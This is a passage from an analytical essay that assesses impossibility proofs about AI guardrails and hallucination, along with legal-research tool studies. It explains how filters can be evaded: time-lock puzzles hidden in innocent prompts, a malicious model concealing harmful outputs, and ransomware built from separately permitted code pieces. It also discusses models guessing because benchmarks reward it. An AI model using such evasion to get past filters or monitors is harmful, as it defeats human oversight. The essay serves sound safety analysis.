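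The guard's developer needs to know which strings in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can work this out for every set. The guard also blocks everything outside the set, which would inconvenience anyone who used the service in a new way. But an attacker would gain nothing by trying new inputs, because a guard without misses still has none when the distribution of inputs changes.

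### Vassilev's proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a much broader claim. According to its news release, a mathematical proof implies that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt can make an AI system disregard them. The trade press repeated the claim in headlines such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

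The proof is the work of Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, and it appeared in the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that blocks certain prompts and a "checker", which takes a statement and a proposed proof of it. The checker accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The argument in the public preprint has four steps:

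1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless opening to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
2. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one text, so T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts T. Its length is a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the program has about 10,015 bits.
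4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would output an x that, according to the checker, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the checker can't verify it for any of them.

The length of the shortest program that outputs a text measures how far the text can be compressed. A million repetitions of the letter "a" have a very short program, while a million random letters almost certainly don't. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used this idea in 1974 to prove a form of Gödel's theorem, and Vassilev applies Chaitin's argument to prompts. The reasoning is essentially correct up to this point.

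Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output x, whereas a guardrail has to determine whether x breaks the policy. One example Vassilev gives earlier of a statement for the checker is that x is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof never shows that a statement of this kind is unverifiable.

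A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" is a counterexample. There are infinitely many such prompts, and all four steps apply to them. For most of them, nobody will ever prove that the shortest program is longer than 20,000 bits, but a word search still blocks them all.

The proof assumes something close to a perfect guardrail. The program in step 3 has to search only the forbidden prompts, so it needs a procedure that identifies them. Making the program search all strings could fix this, but then the policy would play no part in the search.

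A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a simpler counterexample, since it is finite and nobody can evade it. Limiting the claim to useful guardrails, which pass most harmless prompts, would exclude this example but not the word search, which also passes most harmless prompts. The proof also contains no assumption about usefulness that could exclude either example. An attacker can still ask about explosives in other words, but that is a weakness in the policy and has nothing to do with Chaitin's theorem.

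The nearest correct result, by Amer and colleagues, is that if the policy is undecidable and every output is possible, a guard that passes all permitted outputs must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones. Even then, a guard can stop every forbidden output if the developer lets it block enough permitted ones too.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, whose context window limits the length of a prompt and so makes the number of possible prompts finite. If n is large enough, programs of n bits or fewer can output every forbidden prompt, and T is then false for all of them. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem, because the checker doesn't verify T. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and T is false.

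In the remaining case, he repeats the earlier argument "as n grows", but a finite window limits n. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so the shortest program that outputs a given prompt is never much longer than the window. A window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits, at four characters per token and eight bits per character. The search program must also contain the checker. A guard model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each would take up 128 billion bits, about 4,000 times too many for the contradiction to arise. A small program that checks formal proofs might fit.

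Even where the argument works, it does not rule out an exact guard. A finite set of forbidden prompts always has one, for the same reason that a finite set of forbidden answers does. The guard can block a prompt without knowing the length of the prompt's shortest program. Vassilev also observes that a system has far fewer rules than possible prompts, but a single rule, such as the ban on the word "bomb", can cover any number of prompts.

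The proof doesn't seem to have received a published reply, and Amer and colleagues don't cite it. There is good evidence for the practical claim that attackers usually get past guardrails, but it comes from tests such as those by AISI and by Nasr and colleagues, rather than from the proof.

Vassilev's advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers update guardrails to cover what they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. Updates can introduce new false blocks, so developers should repeat their tests on harmless prompts after each one.

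### Filters with less computing power than the model

An exact guard may exist but be too slow to use. Ball and colleagues study what a filter can do when its computing time is limited, and their results depend on cryptography.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. In the version they use, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solution is

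r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after dividing that power of r by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and cryptographers believe that using many computers at once doesn't help. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut, by first replacing the exponent with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The solution is therefore 2⁴ = 16, without ten squarings. With realistic primes and t in the billions, the maker still finishes almost immediately.

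An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker runs a small language model that imitates ordinary users, and uses the hidden bits in place of its random choices. If the model gives "Spain" and "France" a 50% chance each as the next word, a 0 selects Spain and a 1 selects France. The result is ordinary text, perhaps a question about holidays.
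3. The target model recalculates the small model's probabilities, recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter that has much less time than the puzzle requires can't distinguish the hidden bits from random ones, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompt from an innocent one. The theorem requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out blocking everything and means the filter also accepts nearly all of these attacks.

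The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography, but nobody has proved either. Large quantum computers could break the puzzle described here, though researchers have proposed others that may resist them.

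The attacker needs to know the small model of innocent users, and those users' prompts must vary enough to carry the hidden bits. If n is about 2,000 bits, the hidden material is more than 4,000 bits long, so at two bits per token the prompt would need over 2,000 tokens.

The requirement on the target model is much harder to meet. The theorem is that *some* model exists for which every fast filter fails, and Ball and colleagues build that model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They acknowledge in the first version of their paper that this behaviour is contrived. The proof does not imply that a commercial model would recover a request hidden this way.

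They argue that the result matters anyway, because an outside regulator who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, including a malicious one. They add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. The argument is strong for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, but weaker for a developer who trained the model and has no reason to suspect a hidden decoder. Even so, ordinary attackers already exploit the same gap in computing power with simpler codes.

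The result gets stronger if the model's builder cooperates with the attacker. When the two share a secret key, one-way functions are enough to defeat every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one with more computing power than the model. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. With public-key encryption, they don't need to share a secret, because the attacker can encrypt the request with a key the builder has published.

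A filter that changes prompts instead of blocking them doesn't reliably remove the hidden request. For example, it could paraphrase each prompt to try to scramble the bits that encode the request. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive some class of edits, an attacker can hide requests that survive the same edits.

The theorem about input filters doesn't rule out other defences. If the model answers the hidden request openly, an output guardrail may recognise the answer. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle itself, but its owner would have to pay for that computation and make sure the filter was trustworthy. The theorem also doesn't cover guardrails that use the model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's linear probes. Ball and colleagues conclude in the revised version of their paper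 that auditors should have access to a model's internals.

For output filters, they prove that any model can be altered, while keeping a similar running time, so that its outputs are harmful under some measure of harm. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the original model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proof requires a malicious model and a very unusual kind of harm. The altered model creates a time-lock puzzle, which gives it a shortcut to the solution. It encrypts a harmful message with that solution and hides both the puzzle and the encrypted message in its text. The measure of harm depends on the message, which the filter doesn't have time to recover.

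Ball and colleagues agree that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build, so the result has little bearing on abusive language or a plainly written recipe for explosives. They have in mind harm that appears only later, as when a complex business plan cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They prove that undetectable harm of this general kind is possible, but not that business plans are an example of it.

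### Forbidden results from permitted parts

A guard can also enforce its policy perfectly and still fail to prevent harm, because the recipient can process the text further. In 2023, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described two ways this can happen, and argued more generally that censoring outputs by their meaning can be undecidable. Amer and colleagues trace that argument to Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues apply to outputs that describe programs.

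Encryption can hide the meaning of a model's output from a guard. Suppose a model writes "erpe". Moving every letter back three places in the alphabet gives "bomb", but moving the letters back by 2, 17, 5 and 0 places gives "cake". A guard that has only the output can't determine which was meant, because with a suitable key the same four letters can stand for any four-letter word. A guard that also has the prompt may find the key there, unless the model and the user agreed on it somewhere else.

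Amer and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the result that bounded outputs always have an exact guard, because the policies are different. Theirs is a fixed set of strings, and "erpe" either belongs to it or doesn't. The policy that Glukhov and colleagues consider depends on what the recipient can decode, so the same string can be harmless for one reader and forbidden for another.

The other way is composition. Suppose a user asks for three pieces of code on separate occasions: one that lists every file on a computer, one that encrypts a file and one that deletes the original. Backup software uses all three, but together they are also most of what ransomware needs to lock a victim's files and demand payment. A guard that checks each answer separately can correctly allow all three and still let the user assemble a forbidden program.

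A policy that checks single answers could prevent this only by withholding at least one part of every dangerous combination from everyone, including the people who write backup software. A guard could instead check a user's whole request history, but that is a different policy, and the guard may not have all of it. The guard theorem doesn't cover these attacks, because its policy applies to one output at a time.

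The table compares the assumptions and conclusions of these results.

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard theorem (Amer and colleagues) | The generator can produce every string | An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable | How often guards err in use, and what an exact guard for bounded outputs would cost |
| Time-limited checks (Pérez-Acle) | Programs can run the guard on their own code | An always-correct guard needs about as many steps as the time limit allows, for some program | How often such programs occur outside deliberate attacks |
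| Unverifiable statements (Vassilev) | Infinitely many forbidden prompts, and a checker that accepts only proven truths | The checker can't verify some true statements about the length of programs that output a prompt | Whether any prompt evades a given guardrail |
| Input filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist, the filter is much faster than the model, and the model decodes hidden requests | For some models, no such filter can distinguish attacks from innocent prompts | Whether ordinary models have this weakness, and whether access to their internals would solve it |
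| Output filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist, the model is malicious, and recognising the harm takes a very long computation | No efficient filter can detect the harmful outputs | Which real harms are this hard to recognise |
| Encryption and composition (Glukhov and colleagues) | The recipient can decode outputs or combine them | Checking single outputs can't rule out every forbidden result | How much a guard gains from checking a user's whole history |

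## Must a language model sometimes state falsehoods?

Researchers and journalists have called hallucination inevitable, and the ACM Queue article asserts that developers can reduce it but not eliminate it. The undecidability of arithmetic truth doesn't prove this, because a model can avoid false arithmetic by writing only sentences it has checked. Three other arguments start from different premises, and "inevitable" means something different in each.

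### A truth built to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function, a program that returns an answer to every question in finite time. A second function, f, gives the one correct answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

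Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method from the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. List every model in some collection, at every stage of its training, and list every possible question. Then ask model 0 question 0, model 1 question 1 and so on, and define the correct answer to each question as something other than what that model answers. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the result might be:

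| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer (f) | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong about the question that shares its number. To make each model err infinitely often, Xu and colleagues use questions with unlimited possible answers and define the correct answer to question i as one that none of models 0 to i gives. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, which according to the paper covers all existing models. To show that one particular model of any kind errs, the list needs to include only the stages of that model's training.

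The proof is valid, but it defines correct answers without reference to the world. If question 7 asks for the capital of France and model 7 answers "Paris", f counts a different answer as correct. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. That step is weak because proving that some possible truth contradicts the model doesn't imply that the actual truth does. Their f is also computable, so another program could answer every question correctly under f.

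Some tasks are too hard for existing models. One is listing every string of n characters in a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40, there are more than a trillion strings. Another is deciding whether a sentence about whole numbers is true when it uses addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can always do this, but in the worst cases the number of steps grows like 2^(2^(cn)), where n is the length of the sentence and c is a positive constant. These limits are real, but a model that replies "that list is too long to write" hasn't stated a falsehood.

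Like the guard theorem, the argument gives no error rate. A model that is wrong on every question from question 20 onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions. But if users ask question 0 half the time and each later question half as often as the one before, only about one in a million of the questions they ask will be one the model gets wrong.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They strengthen the diagonal result by proving that a single truth function exists on which every computable model errs infinitely often. But they also prove that, for any truth function and any fixed distribution of questions, training can almost certainly bring the probability of a hallucination below any chosen limit. This requires training data that is large enough, contains no errors and comes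 from the same distribution as the questions the model will be asked.

The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the questions and answers from its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. Long questions are rare enough to ignore, and with enough data the program will almost certainly have stored every question below some length. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with that length. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made of letters and spaces, so nobody could collect examples of them all.

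Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend using the program, and they show that no other method needs much less data if it has to work for every possible truth. Real languages have patterns that a model can learn from far fewer examples. The theorem therefore doesn't show that developers can make hallucination negligible in practice, but it does show that diagonalisation can't explain the hallucinations people encounter. Those must come from the data or from how the model learns and computes.

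### Calibration and facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give an argument that does produce a rate. It depends on calibration, the match between probabilities and actual frequencies that a guardrail's score may or may not have. For a language model, they group all the statements that it writes with the same probability z. The model is calibrated if, for every z, the average probability of those statements in ordinary text is also z.

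Calibration is a weak requirement. A weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce calibration. Pretraining adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to real text, and a model at this stage is called a base model. If a base model gives a group of statements too much probability in total, scaling that probability down would improve the model's score, so training tends to remove the mismatch.

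Some facts cannot be inferred from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Ordinary text states many such facts for the first time, so a model that predicts text well has to reserve some probability for statements it has never seen. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the equally plausible false ones, which vastly outnumber them. When the model generates text, the reserved probability leads it to produce new statements of this kind, and nearly all of them are false.

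The hallucination rate should therefore be close to the probability that the next fact in ordinary text is new. An old statistical method estimates this probability as the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other training document. If we remove one document at random from the training data, the chance that no remaining document contains its fact is exactly that share. The next document from outside is in much the same position as the removed one, so its fact should be new with about the same probability.

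For training data with n documents and one fact in each, Kalai and Vempala prove that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind and H is the number of plausible false ones. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

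Suppose the training data contains a billion documents, and 200 million of them each state a fact that appears in no other document. M is then 20%. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, 300F/H is 0.0003, and 7/√n is about 0.0002. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate in at least 19.9% of the statements of this kind it writes.

M is a share of documents, not of distinct facts. If the other 800 million documents repeat 8 million facts a hundred times each, 96% of the distinct facts appear only once, but M is still 20%.

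The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model with a rate of at most M. With probability M, this model picks a random statement that is absent from its training data, and otherwise it repeats a fact from training. If a developer removed the first option, the model would never state a falsehood, but it would assign no probability to new facts, which make up about 20% of ordinary text. Its miscalibration would then be about 0.20, which is enough that the bound would no longer require any falsehoods.

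The version above also requires that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely than another to be true or to turn up in text. Someone who eats at the same café every day violates this, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly. Without the assumption about how often statements turn up, the error term 300F/H has to be multiplied by n. In the example, it would rise from 0.0003 to 300,000, making the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper on the same bounds, also notes that this weaker version becomes useless when the training data is large enough.

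The argument covers only arbitrary facts. There is no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong, because it can learn the rules of arithmetic. The argument also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because real articles usually appear many times in training data. Authors list them on their web pages, and other articles cite them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references for another reason, such as limited capacity to store so many titles.

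Kalai and Vempala's result assumes that training data and the real world share the same distribution, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside as a result about training data that differs from the real world. The two results are compatible because a model with enough data from a fixed distribution will almost never encounter a new fact, so M approaches zero and the bound disappears.

### Telling valid statements from errors

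Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to other kinds of error and to models that answer questions. They compare writing valid statements with the simpler task of classifying a given statement as valid or not. Half of the test statements are valid and drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting as valid any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

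Suppose this classifier wrongly accepts a share x of the errors and wrongly rejects a share y of the valid statements. Two steps connect these mistakes to what the model writes:

1. The model gives each wrongly accepted error a probability above 1/E. There are xE of them, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least x.
2. Rejected statements make up a share y of real text. If the model is calibrated, they also make up a share y of what it writes. The V valid statements can account for at most V/E of this, because each rejected one has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest, at least y − V/E, must be errors.

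The model therefore writes errors with a probability of at least x + y − V/E. The classifier's overall error rate is (x + y)/2, because the test is half valid and half invalid, so

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − V/E − δ,

where δ measures how far the model departs from the calibration used in step 2. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, there are 1,000 plausible errors for every valid statement and δ is zero, at least 19.9% of what the model writes is wrong.

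This version also gives a useful bound for birthdays, which the 2023 version does not. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so 300F/H is about 0.82, larger than any realistic value of M. The 2025 theorem replaces that term with 2/364. For a calibrated model with a billion training examples and a once-seen share of 20%, it gives an error rate of at least 18.9%.

A classification error can come from a weak model rather than a missing fact. An old kind of language model predicts each word from the two words before it. Whether a sentence starts "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases and must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all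 ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. A better model can avoid errors like these, unlike errors in guessing a birthday that the training data doesn't contain.

The bound is hard to apply to a real model because someone has to decide which errors count as plausible. Adding thousands of errors that any model would classify correctly makes the classification test easier and can weaken the bound.

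### Models that decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer the questions stored there, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator to solve properly written sums. It replies "I don't know" to everything else.

The statistical bounds don't apply to this program because it isn't calibrated. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, and it gives no probability to the new facts in such text. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Training after the first stage can also make a model less calibrated. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, though that exam doesn't measure the kind of calibration in the 2023 theorem.

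The program also avoids the diagonal argument by dropping the premise that a model must answer questions it hasn't seen. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" would count as a hallucination whenever f gives another answer. But they concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to a model with an outside source of facts, which is true if the source can supply the correct answer to any question. A model with a fixed database is still a single computable program, so the diagonal argument applies to it unless it declines the questions that the database doesn't cover.

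A system that answers from a table of 500 entries and declines everything else is no use to someone with a different question, and an entry can be wrong or out of date. Another system could generalise beyond its examples and try to write only valid statements, but Kalai and colleagues cite theorems that limit this too. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore give up some of that range to avoid falsehoods.

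### Tests that reward guessing

Models can learn to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and zero from declining, so it should always guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

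"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, including the science exam GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Adding a test for hallucination doesn't remove the incentive to guess if a model loses points on all the other tests by declining to answer.

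Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a mistake costs three points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75% likely to be right.

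The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, three models are each asked 100 questions. The first answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The second gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and declines 45. The third declines all 100.

| Threshold | Cost of a mistake | Always answers | Sometimes declines | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
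| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 5 | 0 |

The model that always answers scores highest under ordinary scoring and lowest when the penalty for a mistake is three points. At a threshold of 0.9, even the second model scores barely higher than a model that never answers. It could do better by declining more of the questions it is unsure about, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, no single model is best at every possible threshold unless it is always right.

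A published hallucination rate also depends on what the tester divides by. The second model's 5 mistakes are 5% of all questions, 9% of the questions it answered and 10% of the questions it didn't get right. For the first model, the same three rates are 40%, 40% and 100%. The ACM Queue article quotes rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 and 39.6% for the older GPT-3.5 on questions about medical documents. Without knowing what share of questions each model declined, readers can't tell whether GPT-4 could answer more questions correctly or just declined more often. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

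The mathematics of the incentive is simple and correct, but it only shows which behaviour earns the most points. Kalai and colleagues also claim that models keep guessing because developers pursue high scores, and they support this mainly with their survey of tests and an analogy with students who bluff in exams. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under both scoring rules and compare how often they state falsehoods. Better scoring wouldn't remove hallucination, because a model that judges its own confidence perfectly and answers only when it is more than 90% sure can still be wrong in almost one answer in ten.

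### What "inevitable" means for one question

Diagonalisation proves only that, for any assistant that always answers, some imaginable set of correct answers would make it wrong infinitely often. This gives no reason to expect the online shop's assistant to tell a customer the wrong arrival date for order 4471.

The statistical arguments apply more directly. The delivery date is an arbitrary fact that isn't in the training data, so a calibrated base model that continues the conversation as ordinary text will probably invent one. The error is "inevitable" only for a model that imitates text this well without knowing the fact. The shop can avoid this by having its software insert the date from the order database, or by having the assistant decline to answer when there is no date to insert.

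If the incentive argument is right, an assistant trained to do well on ordinary tests will tend to guess when the database returns nothing, but developers could change this by rewarding "I don't know". The argument therefore does not show that falsehoods are inevitable.

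## How many false statements can an output check catch?

Suppose an assistant writes an answer with 20 factual claims, each with a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of such answers contain at least one false claim. An output guardrail that catches 80% of false claims cuts the risk per claim from 5% to 1%, but 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of answers still contain a false claim it missed.

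| False claims caught | Answers with an uncaught falsehood |
|---|---|
| none | 64% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a question may get all 20 claims in its answer wrong. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false and uncaught, at most 20 × 1% = 20% of answers contain an uncaught falsehood. The share could be as low as 1% if all the uncaught falsehoods were in the same few answers.

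If a guardrail that catches 80% of false claims also flags 10% of true ones, it deletes 1.9 true claims and 0.8 false ones from an average answer, so about 70% of what it deletes is true. How close a real check comes to catching 80% depends on what it compares the claims with.

### Comparing an answer with a source

One kind of check uses a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to label whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The software splits the draft into claims and uses the classifier to compare each claim with a source text. If the source is "Order 4471 left the warehouse on 3 May" and the claim is "Your order has arrived", the correct label is "neither", and a strict guardrail removes the claim.

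A grounding check tests whether a source supports a statement, so it misses errors in the source itself. If a warehouse worker scanned the wrong parcel, the check passes the false dispatch date because the record supports it. A better classifier doesn't fix this, and an attacker who can edit the source can get any claim approved. The check also flags true claims that the source doesn't mention.

A language model can do the comparison instead of a small classifier. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, notes that such a model can detect subtler errors but has its own tendency to hallucinate.

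If the software has no source to check a claim against, it can look one up. It turns the claim into a search query, retrieves documents and runs the same comparison. The search may return an outdated or irrelevant document, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the claim is false. A simpler version only confirms that a cited document exists, which catches invented references but not false descriptions of real ones.

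Developers also use retrieval before the model writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a database and puts the results in the prompt, so that the model can work from them instead of from memory. Legal publishers have used this method as a selling point for their research tools, which have undergone an unusually careful test.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

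LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compared it with two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and with OpenAI's GPT-4 working without retrieval. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the tools' results. The set had 80 general legal questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 with a false premise, and 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

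The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or if the answer was correct but had no citation for its key claims. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the original grades.

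| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval seems to help, but part of the apparent gain comes from tools declining to answer some questions. Among complete answers, about 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's.

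Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same error rate per word, its 21% would have risen to about 31%. Length would then account for less than half of the gap between the two.

Many of the errors came with real citations, so a check that only confirms that the cited cases exist would miss them. Westlaw attributed a rule to the Supreme Court case *Robers v. U.S.*, in which the court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case by a different judge.

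A grounding check might not have caught another error, because the answer matched a source that was out of date. In response to a trial question that the researchers left out of the results, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for abortion law and linked to a case that no court had overturned. That case described the standard from an earlier decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

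Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after generating the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, the check keeps the false claim but removes the citation that could have alerted the reader, and the claim is harder to verify without it.

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and was criticized for this, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Thomson Reuters replied, in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had used the wrong product. The company had refused them access to the right one, Westlaw's AI tool, three times. After the company granted access, the researchers found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated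 about twice as often as the other two tools.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes the company's description of the method: two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a third settled disagreements. The company said the tests reflected how customers use the tool, so an easier mix of questions could explain some of the gap between 90% and 42%. Trick questions can't explain much of it, because the tools did best on questions with a false premise, and hallucination rates stayed high on general questions such as those from bar exams.

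LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing. It also narrowed its claim in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, promising "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. That promise can be true in the sense that every link leads to a real case, but a lawyer may still find that the case contradicts the answer citing it.

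These figures are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products and doesn't cover their 2025 successors, Lexis' Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel.

A later test had more favorable results for the technology but did not include those two products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 legal research questions to three smaller legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on citing valid sources. Overall, the four products scored 74–78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without AI.

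The graders gave partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five contained a hallucination. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing. Thomson Reuters has since presented its own benchmark. In *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, Alexander (2026), who works for the company, describes it as closer to real legal work.

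### Asking the model again

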